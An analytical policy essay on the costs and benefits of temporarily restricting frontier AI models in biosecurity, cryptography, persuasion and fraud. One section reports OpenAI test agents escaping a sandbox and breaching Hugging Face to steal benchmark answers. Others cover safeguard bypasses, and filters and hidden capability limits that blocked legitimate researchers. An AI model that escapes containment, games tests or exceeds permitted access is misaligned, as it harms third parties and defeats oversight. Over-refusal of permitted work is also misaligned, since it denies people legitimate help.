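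A short delay can reduce risk even if the defence won't be ready when the restriction ends. Suppose that, without a restriction, a dangerous ability would become widespread in January 2027, and that a broad antiviral will be ready in January 2032. People would be exposed for 60 months. A restriction that delays the spread to July 2027 cuts this to 54 months, even if the antiviral arrives on the same date. If attempts are rare and could come at any time, each month of exposure carries about the same risk, so the delay removes about a tenth of the total.

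A six-month restriction won't produce a vaccine that takes ten years to develop, so its value has to come from the harm it avoids during those six months. People who call the restriction pointless because the vaccine takes longer overlook that avoided harm.

### What six months might be worth

That harm can be estimated, very roughly. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts a year, *p* the chance that one succeeds without the restricted model, *u* the factor by which the model multiplies that chance, and *D* the deaths from a success. A delay of *d* years then avoids

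$$L = n\,d\,p\,(u-1)\,D$$

expected deaths.

This example assumes one serious attempt a year, a 0.1% chance that it succeeds, a million deaths if it does, and a restriction that delays attackers by half a year. It also assumes that every attacker would use the restricted model and has no substitute. The table counts each death as a loss of $10 million so that the result can be compared with the costs of a restriction. All these inputs are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

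| Uplift factor | Expected deaths avoided | Value | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uplift) | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.1 | 50 | $0.5 billion | $83 million |
| 1.4 (central estimate from the laboratory trial) | 200 | $2 billion | $333 million |
| 2.6 (upper end of the trial's range) | 800 | $8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 5 | 2,000 | $20 billion | $3.3 billion |

In this example, an uplift of 1.4 means the model raises the chance of a catastrophe over the six months from 0.05% to 0.07%. Restricting it is worthwhile if the restriction costs legitimate users less than $333 million a month, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. The restriction would almost certainly look pointless afterwards, because a catastrophe would be very unlikely even without it.

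The result depends heavily on the uplift figure, which the evidence doesn't establish precisely. The lower end of the trial's range is below 1, which would mean that AI hindered people and that withholding it slightly helped attackers. The trial also measured novices doing laboratory tasks with models from 2025, and nobody has a laboratory figure for scientists using a model from December 2026.

The value is much smaller under less favourable assumptions about attackers. Suppose a serious attempt happens only once in ten years, half the attackers have an equally good substitute, and half of the others wait until the restriction ends. The saving at an uplift of 1.4 then falls by a factor of 40, to five deaths, or about $8 million a month. Many restrictions would cost more than that. If an outbreak killed ten million people instead of one million, every figure in the table would be ten times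 larger.

Parry and colleagues' survey offers a check on these numbers. They asked people to imagine that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. Given that result, the median forecast for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.7% a year, compared with 0.3% if the AI group also stayed at about 5%. This increase of 0.4 percentage points happens to equal the increase in the example at an uplift of 5. The forecast of total risk only slightly more than doubled when the success rate rose fivefold, presumably because much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who are not novices.

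The survey measures how a trial result would change people's beliefs, so not all of the 0.4 points would disappear if one company restricted its model. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. After they saw that AI had helped less than they expected, their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and they expected the success rate with AI to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial. If those forecasts are right, the lower rows of the table do not yet apply.

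The case for a short restriction in biology is reasonable but unproven. It is strongest when the restricted model is clearly better than any model people can download, and weak if the model is new but not clearly better.

### Whether physical obstacles matter more

CSIS puts the opposing case well. A model can explain an experiment, but it can't supply the materials, equipment or repeated practical work, and anyone without those is still a long way from a weapon. On this view, governments should focus on the physical steps, which every attacker has to go through whichever model they used.

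Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people rely too much on one of these obstacles, the practical skill that nobody can learn from a text. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure in the right order in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't require that skill.

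The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, even though they had a stocked laboratory and did not need to hide their work. Inexperience is therefore a real obstacle, but a patient person could overcome it in time.

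Even if the physical obstacles matter more, it doesn't follow that access to a model doesn't matter. An attacker has to get past all of them, so the chances multiply:

$$p = p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{materials}} \times p_{\text{lab work}}.$$

If an attack requires three steps and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that the attack succeeds is 0.1%. A model that doubles the chance of a workable plan raises the total to 0.2%, and DNA screening that halves the chance of getting the materials brings it back to 0.1%. Restricting the model and keeping the screening lowers it to 0.05%. The other steps would stop mattering only if the chance of one were zero.

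The same arithmetic supports making the restriction temporary. With today's 10% chance of getting materials, withholding the model prevents an increase of 0.1 percentage points. If better screening cut that chance to 1%, withholding the model would prevent an increase of only 0.01 points, while biologists would lose just as much. The restriction is therefore most worthwhile while physical defences are poor, and governments can make it less necessary by improving them.

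Multiplying assumes that the model affects only one of the factors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert at getting designs past DNA screening in tests, so a good model may weaken the physical protection too. These tests are hard to interpret, and Anthropic plans to drop its own version because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically. If a model multiplied each of the three factors by 1.4, the overall chance would be 2.7 times as high. But Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made finishing all three core tasks only 1.3 times as likely, so the gains in their trial didn't compound.

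### Safeguards inside open-weight models

A restriction on a closed model stops working when somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model. It could work for longer if the published model were less capable in the dangerous parts of biology. Refusal training doesn't remove that capability, because the knowledge stays in the weights and people can train the refusals away. Some researchers have therefore tried removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it.

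An explainer called *The Open-Weight Problem* summarises the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* filtered biological-weapons material out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored little better than guessing on tests of dangerous biology but kept their general ability. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. After further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered ones.

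Filtering is far better than refusals that simple tricks can bypass, but it leaves some gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it, and no defence in the study held up against an attacker who combined this with retraining. The leading open-weight models are also much larger than those in the study, and a larger model might use the related biology left in its training data to work out some of what the filter removed.

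Filtering probably suits biology better than it suits hacking. Most customers would never notice that a model knew little about dangerous viruses, whereas a model that repairs software has to understand its flaws. The exceptions are virologists and vaccine researchers, who already run into refusals from closed models.

Falling costs limit how long the protection could last. At the rates in Pilz and colleagues' example, the cost of a given result falls about 45-fold in three years. If the cost of retraining a filtered model falls at that rate, a safeguard must cost about $450,000 to undo today if it is to cost $10,000 to undo in three years. Some attackers could pay $450,000 anyway, since they would also need money for a laboratory.

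The protection also has to hold against the most capable person who wants to remove it, because that person can publish the retrained model for novices who could never retrain one themselves, as happened when someone removed GLM-5.3's refusals. Filtering lengthens the delay only if every developer near the frontier does it.

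## Encryption, fraud and persuasion: two contrasting cases

A few months' delay is unusually useful for replacing the encryption that protects websites, bank connections and software updates, because the replacement has existed since 2024 and most of the remaining work is installing it. A broad vaccine, by contrast, doesn't exist yet, so the same delay can't get it to anyone. Delay is also much less useful against fraud and political persuasion, where attackers already have good enough models and defenders have no single fix to install.

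### The December announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet, during tests of models it had not released. These are flaws in the mathematics and not in any one program, so the affected systems need different algorithms. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

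Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The new standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

The official warnings had come three days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. On the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the federal security agency CISA wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*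 (Martin, 2026).

These statements are compatible, because cryptographers call an algorithm broken long before anyone can use the attack. Suppose an algorithm should take $2^{128}$ steps to defeat and someone finds a way to do it in $2^{100}$. A computer doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the new method took $2^{64}$ steps, the same computer would finish in 18 seconds. The public doesn't know where the new attacks fall between these extremes.

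### How long the switch takes

Earlier migrations were slow. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, says that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from an older method, RSA, to elliptic curves. Ten years later, it told those who still hadn't moved to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant algorithms. The first finished standards for these algorithms came out in 2024. If AI had found these weaknesses in 2015 and the details had been withheld for six months, defenders would have had very little to install in that time.

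| System | Target for the switch |
|---|---|
| Chrome's trust in certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve | Ends 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare | 2027, previously 2029 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| The US government's most important systems | 2030 for encryption keys, 2031 for signatures |
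| The rest of the US government | 2035 |

The Chrome date comes from int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), and the Cloudflare date comes from the newsletter BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026). Reports of the American deadlines conflict. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), a presidential order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The table uses the more detailed version from Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), in which the 2030 deadline applies only to the most important systems.

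A rival is likely to find the weaknesses before most of these dates. If the weaknesses date from around October 2026, and AISI's lag of four to seven months for hacking also applied to mathematics, an open-weight model could find them between February and May 2027. That estimate is probably too early, because the lag is measured from a model's release and these models are still unreleased. Nobody has measured the lag for this kind of mathematics, but even a two-year lag would end before Google's target date.

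A partly finished migration still helps a great deal, because each website is safer from the day it switches. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Equipment that nobody can update is harder to migrate. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that military and intelligence agencies may have to keep equipment running for decades. From 1 January 2027, anything new they buy for national security systems must use the new algorithms, which at least stops the problem from growing.

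### Data that attackers have already recorded

Switching protects only what people send afterwards. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. If someone sends a message in year $t$, it has to stay secret for $s$ years, and an attacker gets a working method in year $a$, the attacker can read it while it still matters if

$$a < t + s.$$

Suppose a spy agency records a hospital's encrypted traffic in January 2027 and gets a working method to decrypt it in January 2029. A medical record that should stay private for 30 years is exposed for the last 28 of them. If secrecy about the method delays the agency until 2031, the record is still exposed for 26 years. The same delay fully protects a payment card number that expires in 2030, because the number is worthless by the time anyone can read it.

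Withholding a method therefore protects short-lived secrets well but long-lived ones badly, and for those the date of the switch matters more. If the hospital switches in 2027 instead of 2030, it keeps three years of records away from this attack, whenever the attacker gets the method. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people will care by then who reads their Amazon purchase history.

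Digital signatures prove that a website or software update is genuine. Unlike with encryption, a switch completed before the attack arrives gives full protection, because an attacker has to forge a signature while other machines still trust the old algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, still puts encryption first because of the recordings, but thinks signatures are now urgent too.

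### Whether the announcement helps rivals

The companies kept their methods secret, but on the day of the NSA's warning people started guessing which algorithms were affected. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance had already left those curves out. Then the security expert Bruce Schneier, whom int08h quotes, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

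A rival laboratory now knows that there is something to find, that AI can find it, and roughly where to look, which probably saves it some time. Google's experience is discouraging. In March 2026, it announced a quantum algorithm for attacking elliptic curves and published a proof meant to show that the algorithm existed without revealing it. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. But Google had also published how large a quantum computer the attack needed, which gave others a precise target. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said what resources their attacks would need.

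Rivals might well have found the weaknesses soon anyway, since two companies found them separately within months and elliptic curves are an obvious target. Chinese models are also getting better at this work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that they helped find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposals for new Chinese standards. A Z.ai model contributed to 56. Researchers had been testing these experimental schemes for only two months, so flaws in them are much easier to find than flaws in a curve that cryptographers have studied for decades. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on an experimental signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, which Anthropic could publish because they affected no system in use.

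Silence also has a drawback, because operators who don't know about a flaw have less reason to hurry. Whitehouse complained that some people had treated the British deadlines as optional because quantum computers might never arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without an announcement rivals would take three years to find the weakness and operators would take four years to switch. An announcement that cut these times to two and a half years and two years would help the attackers but still leave everyone safer, because operators would finish switching first. If operators ignored the announcement, it would help only the attackers.

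*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Waiting was hard in this case because rumours had been spreading for about ten days before the official warning. On balance, the announcement looks right, mainly because people could do something useful in response.

The case for stopping the research is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes an Axios report that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. A pause leaves less to steal, but it also stops the best models from testing the replacement, whose security isn't certain. Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Bellovin writes that the attack would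 take a quantum computer larger than the universe, but Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. If they have a worse flaw, it would be far better to find it before the whole internet has moved to them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise thinks that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

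### Political persuasion

The evidence that AI can persuade people is strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI systems were more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

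Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage came from producing more information faster. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Any competent chatbot can produce a lot of text quickly, so withholding the newest model would leave most of this advantage available. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that extra training could make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then a leading closed model.

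The people in these experiments had also agreed to have a conversation. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot about politics, and a better model doesn't help much with that.

The timing of a restriction could matter more than its length. If a new model were much more persuasive than the ones people can download, withholding it for the six weeks before an election would do more good than withholding it for the six weeks after, because voters who later change their minds usually can't rerun the election.

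### Fraud

It is difficult to measure how much fraud AI causes, because victims rarely know whether AI wrote the message that fooled them. AI could already write convincing phishing messages in 2024. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent test messages to 101 people. Of those who got messages that AI had researched and written, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for messages by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in generic phishing messages. Open-weight models have long since overtaken the models of 2024, so criminals can produce convincing messages without the capabilities that companies withhold. Saxe observed that years of AI-written scams hadn't transformed the criminals' business, which also suggests that writing was less of an obstacle than collecting the money and moving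 it before a bank stops them.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. A rule requiring staff to call back on a known number before making a large transfer would probably have prevented the loss, however good the fakes were. British banks check whether the name on an account matches the one the customer typed, and can hold a suspicious payment for up to an extra 72 hours. Since October 2024 they have also had to refund most victims of scams that trick people into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, which gives the banks a reason to prevent these scams.

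So defenders can adapt to fraud, and supporters of restrictions could fairly say they need time to do so. But large changes take years. Britain's six biggest banking groups began checking names in 2020, and the regulator took until late 2024 to extend the checks to about 400 more firms. Small changes, such as a bank's rule for which payments to hold, take days or weeks, and banks make them by studying real attempts, which are constant. A few months without a new model would help most if the model made a new kind of scam possible, such as a voice agent that could run thousands of convincing phone calls at once, and criminals had nothing similar.

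### What separates the cases

| | Encryption | Fraud | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fix exist? | Yes, since 2024 | Only partial ones, such as payment checks | No |
| How fast can defenders install it? | Automatically on many devices, over years on old equipment | Days for one bank's rules, years for a shared system | No fix to install |
| Do attackers already have an adequate tool? | Probably very few do | Yes | Yes |
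| Can anyone reverse the harm? | Not once someone has read a secret | Often, if a bank recovers or refunds the money | Opinions can change back, but election results rarely do |

The third row matters most because a restriction delays very little if attackers already have an adequate tool, even where the harm is permanent and defenders have partly installed a fix. If attackers don't have one, the first two rows determine how much defenders can do with the time, and the last determines how bad it is to finish late. The answers can also change while a restriction is in force. Encryption scores well now because few attackers seem to have the method, but if a rival published it, every system that hadn't yet switched would lose that advantage.

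## What restrictions cost legitimate users, and where their demand goes

Misuse filters block some legitimate work, and most of the loss falls on the few professions whose subjects they cover. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or software flaws. Anthropic said in the same announcement that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

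Both statements can be true at once, as an invented week of a million sessions shows.

| Users | Sessions | Share in which a filter triggers | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life scientists | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| Security staff | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Everyone else | 970,000 | 2% | 19,400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4.4% | 44,400 |

Life scientists account for 2% of the sessions here but 43% of the interruptions. If the overall interruption rate is $F$ and a group makes up a share $w$ of sessions, the group's rate can be as high as $F/w$. At an overall rate of 5%, filters could interrupt every session of any one group that makes up less than a twentieth of the traffic.

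### How often filters block honest requests

Anthropic's 5% figure includes the requests the company most wanted to stop, so it isn't a rate of mistakes. It also doesn't show how many requests the filters caught within a session.

Outside tests cover narrower sets of requests and find much higher refusal rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% if refusals count as wrong answers. The filters must have stopped roughly two in five questions on this ordinary academic test. A user whose question is passed to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, so the lower score overstates what that user loses.

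The same article gives some idea of how much performance drops when safeguards divert a request to another model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. Those tasks may have been harder, in which case the switch of models explains only part of the difference.

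Many of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of the margin, someone who finds a trick that gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless requests, not the dangerous ones beyond them. Anthropic could quickly remove most of the false refusals by shrinking the margin, but such tricks would then be more useful to attackers.

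The restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It wrote that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An update then cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. This mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

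Security staff got some relief in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new model's cyber filters intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the public model look for flaws in source code. Anthropic still diverted requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), building attacks, and finding flaws in programs without their source code. The 85% and 60% figures are relative reductions, so they don't show how many honest requests the filters still stop. Further reductions aren't guaranteed. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking.

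Security researchers' reports are mostly anecdotal. One complained that "even asking for a code review" set off Fable 5's filters, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. Another, Suiche of the security start-up Tolmo, thought it was better to block too much at launch and relax the filters later.

Counting refusals misses some of the costs. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-level models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, which was a problem for companies whose contracts or regulators forbid storing such data. By September it had given eligible customers a way to avoid this storage. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's abilities for AI researchers and developers without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported one day after the launch that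 the company had reversed this decision. A hidden limit does more damage than an open refusal, because a researcher who doesn't know about it may trust a poor answer.

Whether this burden is justified depends on how much harm the filters prevent. If 200,000 life scientists each lost two hours a month, valued at $75 an hour, the filters would cost $30 million a month. In the earlier biological weapons example, withholding a model was worth $333 million a month at an uplift of 1.4, but only $8 million under less favourable assumptions about attackers. The $30 million could therefore be far less than the benefit or several times more, and it doesn't include the cost of any medicines delayed by the filters.

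### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, the filters hindered a company while it was under attack by what turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report says the company ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and disabled certain safeguards to see the models' true abilities. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest.

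The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that connects to the outside to fetch software packages for the sandbox. Forlini (2026) explains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they then took over an unsecured service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the attack in detail, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face believes the agents guessed that it might hold the answers to ExploitGym and tried to steal them instead of solving the tasks. They targeted the system that processes uploaded datasets. One trick made it return the contents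 of its own files, including passwords, and another made it run the agents' code. From there they moved into the internal network.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which failed. The agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. Forlini quotes an employee, Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agents had run every destructive command to the cloud service only as a simulation.

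Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, and then wanted to use AI to read the attackers' log. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the filters on commercial models blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The later report identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

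The team switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on the company's own machines. GLM-5.2 helped rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and decipher most of the encrypted attack code. Hugging Face estimates that AI cut the analysis from days to hours. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which would have been a good reason to choose an open-weight model even if Claude had helped.

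Nobody at Hugging Face knew at the time whose models had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded from this that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine an attack in progress. The Next Web also quotes him as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.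 Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated, pointing out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The incident is good evidence that filters can block an honest defender's work during an attack, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how much harm it does. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't estimate how much time the company lost or attribute any of the damage to the refusals. The company also had the engineers and chips to run a large model at short notice, which a hospital usually doesn't have. We can learn little about criminals from the attackers, which were a developer's own models with safeguards disabled. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, which seems right whatever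 Anthropic does with its filters.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A month earlier, users had lost access to a model altogether. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government placed both under export controls, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

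The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's later tests, less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. They don't prove that the bypass was harmless, however, because it might also have let users find harder flaws that the weaker models couldn't. Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted, says the bypass exposed none of the abilities special to Mythos.

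Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, thought the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for it on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, to get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but it was stricter than before. Its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests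 during routine programming.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was suspended, so few people could have depended on it yet. Its users could go back to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. A suspension after six months would have been much more disruptive, because by then companies would have built products on the model.

#### Whether users moved to open-weight models

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the suspension, and published the weights on 16 June. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought Z.ai was taking advantage of the anger at Anthropic. Almost every researcher and commentator he respected had praised the model after trying it, and he considered it the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent for programming.

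That is evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish that users left, or that the suspension was the reason. GLM-5.2 was better than its predecessors and cheap, so it would have attracted users anyway. Willison lists its usual price as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, though GLM-5.2 tends to use more tokens than other open-weight models.

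There don't seem to be any public usage figures that separate these causes. Useful figures would cover the same customers from before 12 June until well after 1 July and show which of them had used Fable 5. If the suspension caused a lasting shift, those customers should have moved more of their work to GLM-5.2 than the others did, and kept it there after Fable 5 came back.

Anthropic's later pricing decision is weak evidence for the opposite view. The company had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic instead kept the model in its more expensive plans from 20 July. He attributes this mostly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and perhaps to a lesser extent from Kimi K3. If Willison is right, the customers Anthropic feared losing were at least as likely to move to another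 company's monitored service as to an open-weight model.

### Who gets vetted access

Vetted access is meant to spare legitimate specialists these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered approved security professionals some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber filters, and was due to add Mythos-level models. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program removed only the biology restrictions, for people doing professional research and development. OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber.

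A programme of this kind might have solved Hugging Face's problem without changing the filters for anyone else, but only if the company had been approved before the attack, since applying during a break-in would be too late.

Anthropic's announcements don't include a typical approval time, which matters when the restriction lasts only months. If an open-weight equivalent appears after 26 weeks and approval takes six, the applicant loses almost a quarter of the head start. Biologists also had to wait for the programme itself to open. In June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants but had not yet opened enrolment to scientists in general. That three-month wait is long compared with the measured open-weight lag for hacking, which is four to seven months.

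Nationality excluded more people than poor credentials did. At its launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, so hospitals in Ghana and Germany couldn't get it. Anthropic was discussing wider access with the US government. The rule may hurt poorer countries more, because a German hospital can more easily pay a security firm to make up for the missing model than a Ghanaian one can.

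Vetting poses a different problem for independent maintainers. O'Shei argues that it favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts over the open-source projects those companies rely on, which have no such budgets. This is an opinion rather than a count of rejected applications, but it's plausible. A volunteer who maintains a software library at weekends has no employer to vouch for the work, and a three-person laboratory has nobody whose job is to fill in forms. Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it rejects or where they come from.

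Developers can help some of these people without approving them one by one. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws, which covers much of what a maintainer needs. Claude Security, the scanning product, now uses Mythos 5.1, so a customer gets the stronger model's findings and suggested repairs but can't direct the model at someone else's system. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because a virologist needs to ask open-ended questions.

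### What safety loses when users leave

Critics also argue that restrictions make everyone less safe by driving honest users to models that nobody monitors. But monitoring an honest virologist prevents no attacks, so safety loses nothing directly when that virologist leaves. It loses something if people who intend harm leave too, and if the developer would have caught them. Let $N$ be the number of users who leave, $m$ the share who intend harm and $c$ the chance that monitoring would have stopped each of them. The number of attackers who escape is then

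$$E = N\,m\,c.$$

If 50,000 users leave a monitored service and one in 10,000 of them intends harm, five potential attackers leave. If monitoring would have stopped a fifth of them, one attacker escapes as a result. If monitoring would have stopped none, the departures don't reduce safety, however many users leave. Critics who call monitoring useless therefore can't easily argue that losing it is dangerous.

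The evidence on $c$ is mixed. Monitoring seems to work against large, repetitive abuse. Anthropic has identified large attempts to distil its models, which often involve thousands of fake accounts and so leave an obvious pattern. In September it also disclosed five worrying uses of Claude in biology, which suggests that it sometimes notices individuals too, including scientists. But Anthropic didn't stop the hacker in Addis Ababa, whom an outside security firm identified.

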